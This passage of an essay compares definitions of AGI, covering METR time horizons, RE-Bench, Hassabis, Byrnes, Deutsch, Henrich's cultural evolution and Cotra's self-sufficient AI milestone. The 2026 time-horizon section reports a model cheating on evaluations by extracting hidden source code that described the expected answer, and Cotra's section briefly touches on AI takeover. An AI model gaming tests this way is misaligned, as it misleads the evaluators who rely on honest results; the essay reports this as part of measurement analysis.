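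METR also doesn't count many short tasks as one long task. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do it in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand. Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem was a long task in this sense.

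### How a time horizon relates to t-AGI

On METR's tasks, a 50% time horizon is fairly close to the t in t-AGI, although a 50% success rate looks like a lower standard than Ngo's, which requires a system to beat most experts. METR measures a task's length by the geometric mean time of successful human attempts, and about half of those attempts will usually have taken longer than that. If METR had stopped everyone at that point, at most about half of all attempts would have succeeded. So a system with a two-hour horizon does roughly as well on two-hour tasks as professionals with a two-hour limit, or slightly better.

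*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI systems directly with METR's human baselines and points out that the task times come only from people who succeeded. It is uncertain how much leaving out the failed attempts matters. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with failed human attempts included, and they rose by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

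The important difference is that Ngo's t-AGI covers most cognitive tasks, while METR's main suite covers a few technical fields. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. METR also compares AI with people who are new to a project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. Someone who has worked on the same code for years might finish a "two-hour" task much faster, which is similar to Byrnes's point about Witten but on a smaller scale.

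Like Ngo, METR gives the machine a lot of freedom. The AI systems have time and token limits (a token is a short piece of text), but METR checks whether the token budget was large enough, and the AI's speed does not affect the result. Removing some of this freedom can make a large difference. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without letting it write out its reasoning before answering, and estimated that its 50% horizon was probably 15–40 minutes. METR's estimates for models that can reason in writing are far longer, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the tests used different tasks.

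### Time horizons in 2026

During 2026, AI systems became too capable for METR's tasks to measure precisely. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought her forecasts were much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

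In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these cheating attempts.

| Model | Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
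|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard method | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard method | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Counted as failure (standard method) | About 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Discarded | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Counted as success | Over 270 h | Not given |

METR did not consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement, and it had warned since May that its suite was unreliable above 16 hours. Small choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach the limit of the suite. When METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

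The human data for long tasks are weak too. When METR (2026) announced the current suite, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. A claim that an AI matches a professional who has twelve hours therefore depends mostly on METR's estimates of how long a professional would take.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on November 20, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information. The length of tasks that models can finish now doubles roughly every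 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in METR's original data for 2019 to 2025.

The update also included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. The models' weakness on these tasks gives Byrnes some support. Two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI, depending on whether a program can check the answer. But these results do not establish his much stronger claim that language models will never be able to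 do original research.

Even within METR's software tasks, difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with the time people need. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. A system therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Ngo implicitly treated such steps as comparable by guessing that t would grow tenfold every year and a half.

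In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam compares estimates based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the METR-based estimates for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's internal horizon is only about 12 minutes. However, the METR-based figures are extrapolated from a general index of AI capabilities, and Naam discusses the criticism that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. METR also reports that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program scores it. This makes it believable that time horizons overstate performance in real work, though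 not that they do so by as much as Naam calculates.

### RE-Bench: the same time limit for people and AI

Ngo's framework and METR's time horizons both limit the humans' time far more than the machines'. *RE-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of machine-learning research by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, instead gives people and AI systems the same amount of time. It has seven open-ended problems. In one, the goal is to minimize the running time of a program that trains a language model, without changing what the program does. Others involve writing fast code for graphics processors or using small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run.

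Each problem comes with a working but poor solution, which scores 0. The researchers also wrote a strong reference solution, which scores 1, and a solution better than the reference can score more than 1. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They made some progress in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. The researchers gave the same problems to AI agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, the leading models of the time.

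With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agents. This is the same kind of reversal as in the invented example of Ruth and Karl, but with real people and a difficult task.

The agents probably led under short time limits because they could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they made progress while the experts were still reading the code. One agent wrote faster code for a graphics processor than any of the experts did. But the agents gained less from extra time than the experts did. They did best when the researchers divided a long time limit into many short runs and kept the best result, so what an agent learned in one run did not help it in the next.

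The researchers got the 32-hour figure for experts by combining separate eight-hour attempts by different people and taking the best score. The figure therefore reflects the advantage of choosing the best of about four experts, and one person who had worked on the same problem for four days might have done better or worse. Ngo's definition would also change the eight-hour comparison, because only the experts would have to stop after eight hours. The agents could continue for as long as their results kept improving.

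METR now includes RE-Bench problems in the task suite it uses to estimate time horizons, so newer models' results on them contribute to a single overall figure. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, which implies a better than even chance of success on a typical eight-hour task and suggests that it would no longer fall behind the experts at eight hours. But the horizon measures success on a mixed set of tasks rather than scores at 2, 8 and 32 hours, so it does not show whether people still gain more than models from extra time.

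METR still uses similar optimisation problems. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 relied mainly on one such problem, training a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

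Experts now use AI for this kind of work, which makes it harder to say what a person can do in eight hours. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a language model, much like one of the RE-Bench problems. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that the others reached in eight. Ngo's definition does not specify which tools the experts may use. If they may use the latest AI, a system that qualified as an eight-hour AGI one year could fail the next because the experts had better assistants.

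## AGI as everything humans can achieve with time, collaboration and resources

The wide definition removes the limits that Ngo's framework and METR's time horizons place on people. It counts anything people can achieve with as much time as they need, the necessary money and equipment, other people to work with, and the knowledge of earlier generations. An AI system is an AGI under this definition if it, or a group of its copies, can achieve all of that.

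These four conditions can vary separately. Let G(t, r, n, k) be the set of everything that n people can achieve in time t with resources r, if they start with knowledge k. Increasing any one of the four never shrinks the set, because people can stop early or leave extra money unspent. A ten-minute definition covers the small part of G where t is ten minutes, n is 1 and r is a desk and a pencil. The wide definition covers every combination of the four that people could really have.

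The word "can" leaves the wide definition partly open. People have landed on the Moon but not on Mars, and nobody knows whether they will ever cure ageing. Its supporters usually point to things people have already done, which gives a minimum for G but not the whole of it.

### What each condition adds

Albert Einstein took eight years to develop general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. He began in 1907, when he realised that a person in free fall would not feel his own weight. In the winter of 1912–13 he considered equations close to the right ones, but rejected them and spent more than two years on a flawed alternative. If he had faced a deadline before November 1915, he would have had a wrong theory or none.

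Money and equipment mattered less for general relativity, since Einstein needed little more than paper and a salary to develop it. Testing the theory took more resources. In 1919 British astronomers travelled to Brazil and Príncipe to photograph stars during an eclipse and measure how far the Sun bent their light. Resources are the main constraint on some other achievements. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion, and engineers with a tiny fraction of that could not have reached the Moon just by taking longer.

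Other people supplied what Einstein lacked. He did not know the mathematics of curved spaces, so in 1912 he asked a former classmate, Marcel Grossmann, who found it in the literature and wrote a paper with him. Michele Besso helped him check an early version of the theory against Mercury's orbit, which the theory got wrong. In 1915 the mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita found an error in one of Einstein's proofs. Even with this help, general relativity was largely one person's work, whereas Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its peak.

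Einstein also inherited most of what he used. Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces in 1854, and Levi-Civita and Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro had published methods for calculating with them by 1900. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. An equally gifted physicist in 1750, with the same eight years and friends as clever as Einstein's, would almost certainly not have found general relativity.

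If the AI system also gets this inherited knowledge, it has to add something to it, as Einstein did. A much more demanding version of the definition requires AI systems to be able to create that knowledge themselves, as humanity did over thousands of years, starting without science or writing. Language models learn from human text, so they always start with inherited knowledge.

### Hassabis and the example of the brain

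Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans have. In a February 2026 conversation in Bangalore, transcribed in IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), he said he had used this definition since he began working on AI. He reasons that the brain is the only known proof, perhaps in the universe, that general intelligence is possible. To count as AGI, a system would therefore have to be able to do everything people can do with "this brain architecture".

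Hassabis was more specific at Davos a month earlier, in Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*. His "all" includes the best work of the scientists and artists people most admire. A system has to come up with an important conjecture as well as prove one, and start a new genre of art as Picasso or Mozart did. He also requires the physical skill of elite athletes, although DeepMind's own *Levels of AGI* framework leaves physical tasks out.

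Kantrowitz suggested that such a system would already be a superintelligence. "Of course not," Hassabis replied, because individual humans have done these things. He would reserve the term superintelligence for abilities no brain has, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. But critics complain that no individual would meet his standard for AGI, because he wants one system to match Einstein, Mozart and the athletes at Davos.

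Hassabis's argument from the brain supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible and is a sensible place to look for what generality involves, but this doesn't mean that a system must match the best human brains to be general. Similarly, birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but an aeroplane didn't have to land on a branch to count as flying. A mind could perhaps learn any subject that people can without matching the best people in any of them. Hassabis would have to say whether such a mind lacks generality or only talent.

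Hassabis's definition is also narrower than the wide definition in one respect. His examples are individuals who had years to work and a civilisation's knowledge to draw on, so he allows t and k to be large but says little about n, the number of people. Some human achievements, such as landing on the Moon, required many people working together.

In January Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away. By October he had shortened his forecast to two to three years while keeping the same definition, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), so the change reflects what he sees as faster progress, not a lower standard. In January he also described AI systems as nowhere near true invention, however many of Erdős's problems they solved. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is far more important than most of those problems, but by his standard the proof still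 answers a question that a person asked in 1859. However, the distinction between solving and inventing isn't sharp, because hard proofs often require new concepts.

The DeepMind Institute, which he directs with Shane Legg and James Manyika, defines AGI in almost the same words. In its launch essay, the institute acknowledged that current systems still failed at some basic tasks but expected those gaps to close soon (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Two weeks after Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era, Legg thought it was premature to say that AGI had been achieved.

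### The relativity test

In Bangalore, Hassabis also proposed training an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. (The transcript misprints the year as 1950, but Asiae's *DeepMind CEO* has it right.) He called this a true test of a full AGI and thought AI was still a few years from passing it. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* quotes another version, in which he asks whether a system that plays Go at world-champion level could have invented the game.

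A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. By the end of that year, Einstein had published the idea he had in Bern and used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight, though his figure was about half the correct one. The system could read both papers, so it would start halfway through the discovery, with the mathematics already in print and the most important physical insight already found. Testing the whole discovery would require a cutoff of 1906, before either paper was published.

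The researchers running the test could also give away part of the answer. They know that gravity is the right problem, that it has a solution, and roughly what the solution looks like. Einstein had to choose the problem himself, and Max Planck is said to have advised him against it. If the researchers ask for a theory of gravity that is consistent with special relativity, they have made that choice for the system. They would also have to keep every later text out of the training data, including modern introductions to old books.

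Passing would be impressive even with these advantages, but failing would mean much less, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 had access to the same papers and did not find general relativity. One attempt by an AI system is comparable to one physicist's attempt, so a fair version of the test would allow many attempts, or many copies that could discuss their ideas. Hassabis does not specify how many attempts the system gets or how long it can run.

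The test also covers only part of his definition. General relativity required almost no equipment and few collaborators, so the test mainly measures what a mind can do with time and inherited knowledge. A system could pass and still be unable to run a laboratory, manage an engineering project or paint. Passing would identify "a full AGI system" only if the ability to make one such discovery guaranteed all the other abilities. Nothing in human experience suggests that it does, since Einstein could not have run Apollo or painted like Picasso.

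### Byrnes and figuring things out

Steven Byrnes defines AGI more by learning than by achievement. A reader's comment on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* quotes his view that what makes a system an AGI is the ability to work out how to do something unfamiliar, not already knowing how to do many things. By this definition, a program that could answer every textbook question might not be an AGI, while one that started out knowing nothing might be.

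Byrnes's best-known example is from *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), where he argued that AI could not write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human intervention, although people and groups of people can. If people were like the AI systems of the time, he wrote, they could do some parts of running a company, but angels would repeatedly have to step in, assign tasks and keep the project on track. Groups of people got to the Moon without angels, so groups of AGIs should be able to do such things without people. The company example illustrates the gap he saw between AI and people, but it is not his definition of AGI.

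Founding a company is a good example of what this definition covers, because the founder cannot know in advance what she will have to learn. She may begin with a product, discover that nobody wants it, learn enough accounting to see that the money will run out, and hire someone who understands a technology she doesn't. An AI system could do each of these tasks very well and still fail to build the company if nobody told it which one to do next.

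Byrnes supports his definition by pointing out that about eight billion people share what is basically one brain design. Someone who wants to go into industrial design can learn it without anyone having to breed a new kind of human first. Someone who has never controlled a particular robot remotely can become fairly good at it within hours. The same brain design evolved on the African savannah, yet it produced farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which had much to do with survival there. Byrnes concludes that these abilities came from learning, not specialised instincts, and that an AGI should likewise need no new research and development for each new job.

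This is a good reason to want a definition that tests learning, but it does not show how much learning to require. Byrnes's description covers both figuring out how to use an unfamiliar machine, which almost everyone can do, and figuring out how to build a billion-dollar company, which very few people can. Someone could therefore accept his idea and set the standard much lower than he does.

Byrnes (2024), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, sets a standard that includes groups as well as individuals. He describes future systems that invent science and technology from scratch and collaborate "at civilization-scale". He imagines giving an AI some starting capital and having it found a company as skilfully as the best remote-only human chief executive, then repeating this with millions of copies. He thinks the definition should capture what would transform the world, and that a system that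 merely answers quickly would transform it less.

Byrnes's definition does not depend on his doubts about large language models. If one of them founded and ran such a company on its own, it would meet the definition, and his doubts would have been wrong.

### Deutsch and universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch gives a more theoretical reason for ignoring time limits. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He compares them to computers. An old laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory, because both are universal computers.

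Deutsch thinks that minds capable of creating explanations are similar. Suppose someone claims that aliens understand a theory no human could grasp. If the theory is too long to remember or would take too many years to work through, people can use notebooks, computers and longer lives. If the obstacle is something else, no step-by-step explanation could make the theory clear. Deutsch thinks this amounts to saying that part of the world cannot be explained at all, which he rejects as an appeal to the supernatural.

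If he is right, a ten-minute test measures speed and memory, which computers already have in abundance, and misses what makes human intelligence general. In his view, extra time and equipment let people use an ability they already have.

Deutsch's argument leads to a different definition from Byrnes's or Hassabis's, though. A universal explainer need not have explained anything yet, so a slow, ignorant and lazy system could qualify, just as a person who never studies physics is still capable of understanding it. Universality also doesn't come in degrees. The definition is very hard to test, because a system with many narrow abilities could produce a finite list of successes, and a failure could mean that the system needed more time.

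The comparison with computers is also weaker than it looks. Turing defined a computing machine exactly and proved that one such machine can imitate all the others. Nobody has defined an explanation that exactly, let alone proved that every mind able to create some explanations can create all of them. Hassabis's argument for the generality of the brain has the same gap, because he also compares the brain with a Turing machine.

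### Cumulative culture

Research on cultural evolution makes the strongest case for including other people and their accumulated knowledge. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe most of their achievements to learning from one another. In a process called cumulative culture, people copy what works, improve it slightly and pass it on, so that after many generations they have tools and techniques that no one person could have invented.

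One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate a fern called nardoo, which contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1 and is harmful if prepared badly. The explorers learned to grind it into flour but did not follow the whole local method. They ate large amounts, grew weaker and died. John King, another member of the expedition, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Burke and Wills were strongly motivated and had several weeks, but they could not figure out what the Yandruwandha had learned from their parents.

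This is a difficulty for Byrnes's definition if it applies to individuals. People often fail when they face an unfamiliar problem alone, and what looks like a talent for working things out is partly a talent for learning from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at tasks about space, quantities and causes, but much better at learning a solution by watching someone. Byrnes can correctly reply that the Yandruwandha method also came from human brains, over many generations, but then the wide definition describes what populations can do.

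Henrich described the effect of population size with a simple model in 2004. Everyone in a group of N people tries to copy the most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, but they vary, and occasionally someone does better than the person she copied. The average skill then changes in each generation by

change = −a + b × (0.577 + ln N)

Here a is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and b is how much copies vary. In a larger group, the best copy is likely to be better, and the next generation learns from it.

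Suppose a = 7 and b = 1. With 100 people, the change is −7 + 0.577 + 4.605, or about −1.8, so the skill declines. With 5,000 people who are individually no more intelligent, it is about +2.1, so the skill improves. A group needs roughly 616 people to keep the skill from declining.

Henrich used the model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians apparently lost some complex tools after rising seas cut them off from the Australian mainland. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) disputed this, arguing that archaeological and ethnographic records do not support a general link between population size and cultural complexity. But the case for counting collaboration doesn't depend on that link. People make modern computers together even though no one person knows how to make everything in them, from the refined silicon to the software.

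### A self-sufficient AI population

Ajeya Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI because people can interpret it so differently. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she proposed a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as a more extreme milestone, which she considers easier to recognise. This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

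The AI systems would first have to keep the power on, using robots to repair and eventually replace the equipment. For a while, they could run more copies by making their software more efficient. After that, they would need to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power stations. Over longer periods, they would have to find new materials when old ones ran short, cope with pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against dangers such as solar storms. Cotra expects this to eventually require science beyond anything humans know.

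This rules out any outside help, which is the role the angels play in Byrnes's analogy. A company run by AI could still buy electricity, chips and legal advice from people, but a self-sufficient AI population could not buy anything from outside. In terms of G, the AI systems have to match everything humanity does to keep its industry going, with no time limit.

But AI systems could reach Cotra's milestone without meeting Hassabis's definition. A self-sufficient population would need excellent engineers but no painters. It could survive for centuries without producing a new genre of music, and Hassabis would then say that it lacked some human abilities. AI systems could also meet Hassabis's definition without being self-sufficient, because Cotra's milestone depends partly on where people have put AI to use. If AI systems could build power stations but people still did that work, the systems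 might not have enough robots to keep the grid running when the people died.

Cotra considers this dependence an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. Anyone who disagrees is disagreeing with her about the future, not just about the meaning of a word. She also chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves.

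She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. She expects a period before then when nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient yet, because AI does most of the research, many robots are at work, and it is unclear whether anyone could replace the few people still involved.

### Comparing groups of people with groups of AI systems

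If people may collaborate, AI systems should be allowed to as well. Ngo's (t,n)-AGI, which compares a system with n people, sets the size of the human group but not the number of copies of the AI system. One natural rule is to match a thousand people with a thousand copies, and another is to give both sides the same budget. An equal budget could buy far more copies than people. Byrnes imagined copies that cost $0.10 an hour, and at that price a thousand of them could run day and night for a year for $876,000, which would pay for only a small team of specialists. The wide definition doesn't need either rule, because it only covers whether AI systems can do something at all, but a rule is needed to claim that they do it better than people.

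A thousand copies are also not equivalent to a thousand people. In Henrich's model, groups improve because their members vary, and copies of one program may all make the same mistake. If b is zero, adding more copies changes nothing. A program can copy a file perfectly, so a could be zero too, and the group would then preserve everything it knew without ever improving. Real AI agents do vary, because developers build randomness into their output and can give them different instructions, but it is not clear how this variety compares with that among people who have lived different lives.

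Inherited knowledge is just as hard to equalise. People often point out that a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on enormous amounts of data. Byrnes agrees that the comparison is unfair, because the teenager also has about 18 years of other experience. He proposes giving a general learning algorithm the equivalent of those 18 years through virtual worlds, books and videos, followed by 30 hours of driving. He argues that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person, since companies would have chosen this easier method if it worked.

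His correspondent thought there was about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing reinforcement-learning system could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied real driving. The larger system would need over a thousand times as much memory as the computer in a Tesla, which would explain why no company has done it. Two years is much more driving than the teenager gets, but much less than the teenager's total experience. So even when both sides want a fair comparison, they can disagree about which experience to count.

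In 2026 teams of AI agents completed two mathematical projects of a size that had previously taken large groups of people years. Both involved computer-checked proofs, in which every step is written in a formal language so that a program can verify it. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In October Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by its staff took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

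For comparison, a team from Microsoft Research and the French institute Inria finished a computer-checked proof of one early part of the classification in 2012. The original proof of that part is 255 pages long, and the team needed about six years. The AI agents had better software and more existing work to build on, but these projects are still strong evidence that AI systems can collaborate on something large.

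Both projects began with proofs that people had already found. Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and about a hundred mathematicians worked on the classification over several decades. The agents' task was to turn these proofs into a form that a computer can check. This is difficult and involves filling gaps, but it is a different achievement from finding the proofs.

A researcher at Anthropic and the staff at Axiom directed the agents, so these were mixed teams of people and AI. In Byrnes's analogy, the people were the angels. It matters whether they chose a goal and then waited 11 days, or decided every morning which part of the proof to work on next. One way to find out how much they contributed would be to give another team of agents a comparable theorem, with an agent in the researcher's place, and see whether the team still finished the proof.

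Mixed teams also make it harder to say what humans can achieve. With enough computing power, Axiom's staff produced a computer-checked classification in 24 days. If AI counts as one of the resources people may use, then that classification is something humans can achieve, and the standard rises with every better model, as it would under Ngo's definition. To avoid this, the wide definition has to exclude AI from those resources, even though it allows telescopes, rockets and ordinary computers.

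## Whether the wide definition asks too much

People are the standard example of general intelligence, and the only one that nearly everybody accepts. But no person can do everything that humans can achieve. The mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups could not have removed a brain tumour, and few brain surgeons could follow the classification. Critics of the wide definition turn this into an argument against it:

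1. Ordinary people have general intelligence.
2. No person can do everything that humans can achieve.
3. According to the wide definition, a mind has general intelligence only if it can do everything that humans can achieve.
4. So, according to the wide definition, no person has general intelligence.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, so one of the premises must be rejected. The critics reject the third, and the wide definition with it. A defender could instead say that "AGI" names a technological milestone and was never meant to apply to people. This is consistent, but if people do not have general intelligence, Hassabis can no longer point to the brain as proof that such intelligence is possible.

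A critic writing on the forum LessWrong in July 2025 argued that requiring an AI to do anything a human can do on a computer means requiring the abilities of geniuses, because people differ so much. Yet the requirement sounds as if it asks only for normal human ability. According to the critic, commentators then say human-level AI is far away because current models fall short of a standard that almost no human meets.

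The critic thinks any definition of general intelligence should include at least the average person. A "baby AGI" would solve unfamiliar problems at a level within the human range, even if below average, and the critic thought such systems already existed. A "weak AGI" would reason as well as an average person but might have poor memory or perception, and a "strong AGI" would do everything the average person can do on a computer. The critic also has a practical concern that if people withhold the term until a system matches the best humans, they may not notice how fast AI is moving through the range of ordinary ability. A comment in *Nature* in February 2026 used a similar argument to conclude that AI had already reached human-level intelligence.

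### The billion-dollar company

The same critic had argued with Byrnes about his example of an AI that founds a company and grows it to $1 billion a year in revenue. The critic took this for Byrnes's definition of AGI and called it an insane standard. Very few people can build such a company, and those who can need years, so an AI that could do it on demand might already be a weak superintelligence.

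Byrnes answered that it was only an example, and a deliberately extreme one. He wanted to show how much AI would still have left to achieve to people who cannot imagine what would remain once it could answer all 2,500 of the very difficult questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

His answer cleared up the misunderstanding, but he and the critic still disagreed. The critic accepted that an AGI should be able to figure out things it does not know, but pointed out that people vary enormously in how well they do this. For example, a genius could work out how to solve a differential equation after reading an explanation of basic calculus, but an average person could not.

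The calculus example has an unstated time limit. Someone who reads an explanation and then has to solve an equation has perhaps an afternoon. Students with no special talent learn to solve simple differential equations over a year or two of lessons, so the example partly shows that people learn at different speeds. But extra time would not remove the whole difference, since most people would not build a billion-dollar company however long they tried.

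In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg made a similar objection to a smaller version of the test, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million. He said that a lot of people would struggle to do this, while a trading program that can do nothing else might manage it. The test could therefore exclude general minds and admit narrow programs. Narrow programs would have more trouble with Byrnes's test, because a company is hard to build with a single skill.

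### Whether exceptional abilities are what matter

One reader defended the demanding standard by saying that everything interesting humanity does depends on abilities most people lack. On this view, a system with only average abilities would not achieve the purpose of building AGI.

This is plausible for scientific discoveries and great art, but not for most of the work that keeps a society going. Most of the people who worked on Apollo were not geniuses, and the rockets would not have flown without the people who did the welding, sewing, typing and checking. An AI that could only do what ordinary employees do would still change the world if it were cheap and companies could run millions of copies.

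Legg's remarks seem to support both sides. In an earlier interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that human-level AI would be "economically transformative" because machines could then do the cognitive work people do in the economy (transcript in Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*). In the 2025 podcast, he said that an AI with typical human abilities would not necessarily revolutionise the world, because the typical person is not a Mozart or an Einstein. The two remarks are compatible if an upheaval in the labour market does not require the exceptional minds that a revolution in physics does.

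The defence also rests on a confusion between importance and generality. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that a technology such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. Similarly, exceptional abilities could be the most important thing about humanity without being what makes human intelligence general.

### What people used to mean by AGI

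Another defence of the wide definition is historical. The same reader argued that people had spent years reading about how AGI might kill everyone, so the term brings that kind of system to mind. The AI of 2025 was not what people had been discussing as AGI for the previous 15 years.

The history is more mixed than this suggests. The critic replied that both Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the *AI 2027* scenario attribute the most extreme outcomes to superintelligence, not to AGI. Legg recalled on the podcast that people online soon began asking when AGI would arrive, and the name of a field came to mean a kind of machine that nobody had defined. Some imagined a machine decades away and defined it by how much it would transform society. Legg thought of the moment when machines could do the cognitive tasks people typically do.

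Others remember a lower standard. *AGI is Here*, a post from February 2026, describes what its writer would have expected of AGI in 2018, including novel reasoning, planning and achieving goals, and argues that the models released that month could do these things. One person's memory of an eight-year-old opinion is weak evidence, but it suggests that people were not all using the term the same way.

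Even if the historical record were clear, it would support defining AGI by its consequences rather than by everything humans can achieve. An AI that took over most office work but could not make scientific discoveries would have enormous consequences without meeting the wide definition.

### The capacity to learn

The best reply relies on Byrnes's view that what matters is the ability to learn, not a complete set of skills. Nobody is both a brain surgeon and an expert on finite simple groups. But some people, who like everyone else started out with neither skill, could have learned either one.

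Legg notes that nobody expects a new employee to know everything on the first day, but she does have to learn the job over time. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence in 2019 by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and a talk published by AI Engineer describes humans as extremely efficient at this. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) also requires that a system be able to learn, because developers cannot prepare it in advance for every possible use.

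But this view leaves open how well the system has to learn. A standard that ordinary people could meet would not include achievements like general relativity, while requiring a system to learn physics as well as Einstein did would again set a standard that almost everyone fails.

Byrnes can avoid this dilemma by applying the definition to the brain design that people share rather than to an individual. The third premise of the argument would then be about designs, and the human design would pass. This seems to me a good answer, but it changes what an AI company would have to show. A million copies of one trained model are more like a million copies of one person than like humanity, and most people would not discover general relativity however many copies of them there were. A company's training method is the closer equivalent of a brain design, since the same method can produce many different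 models.

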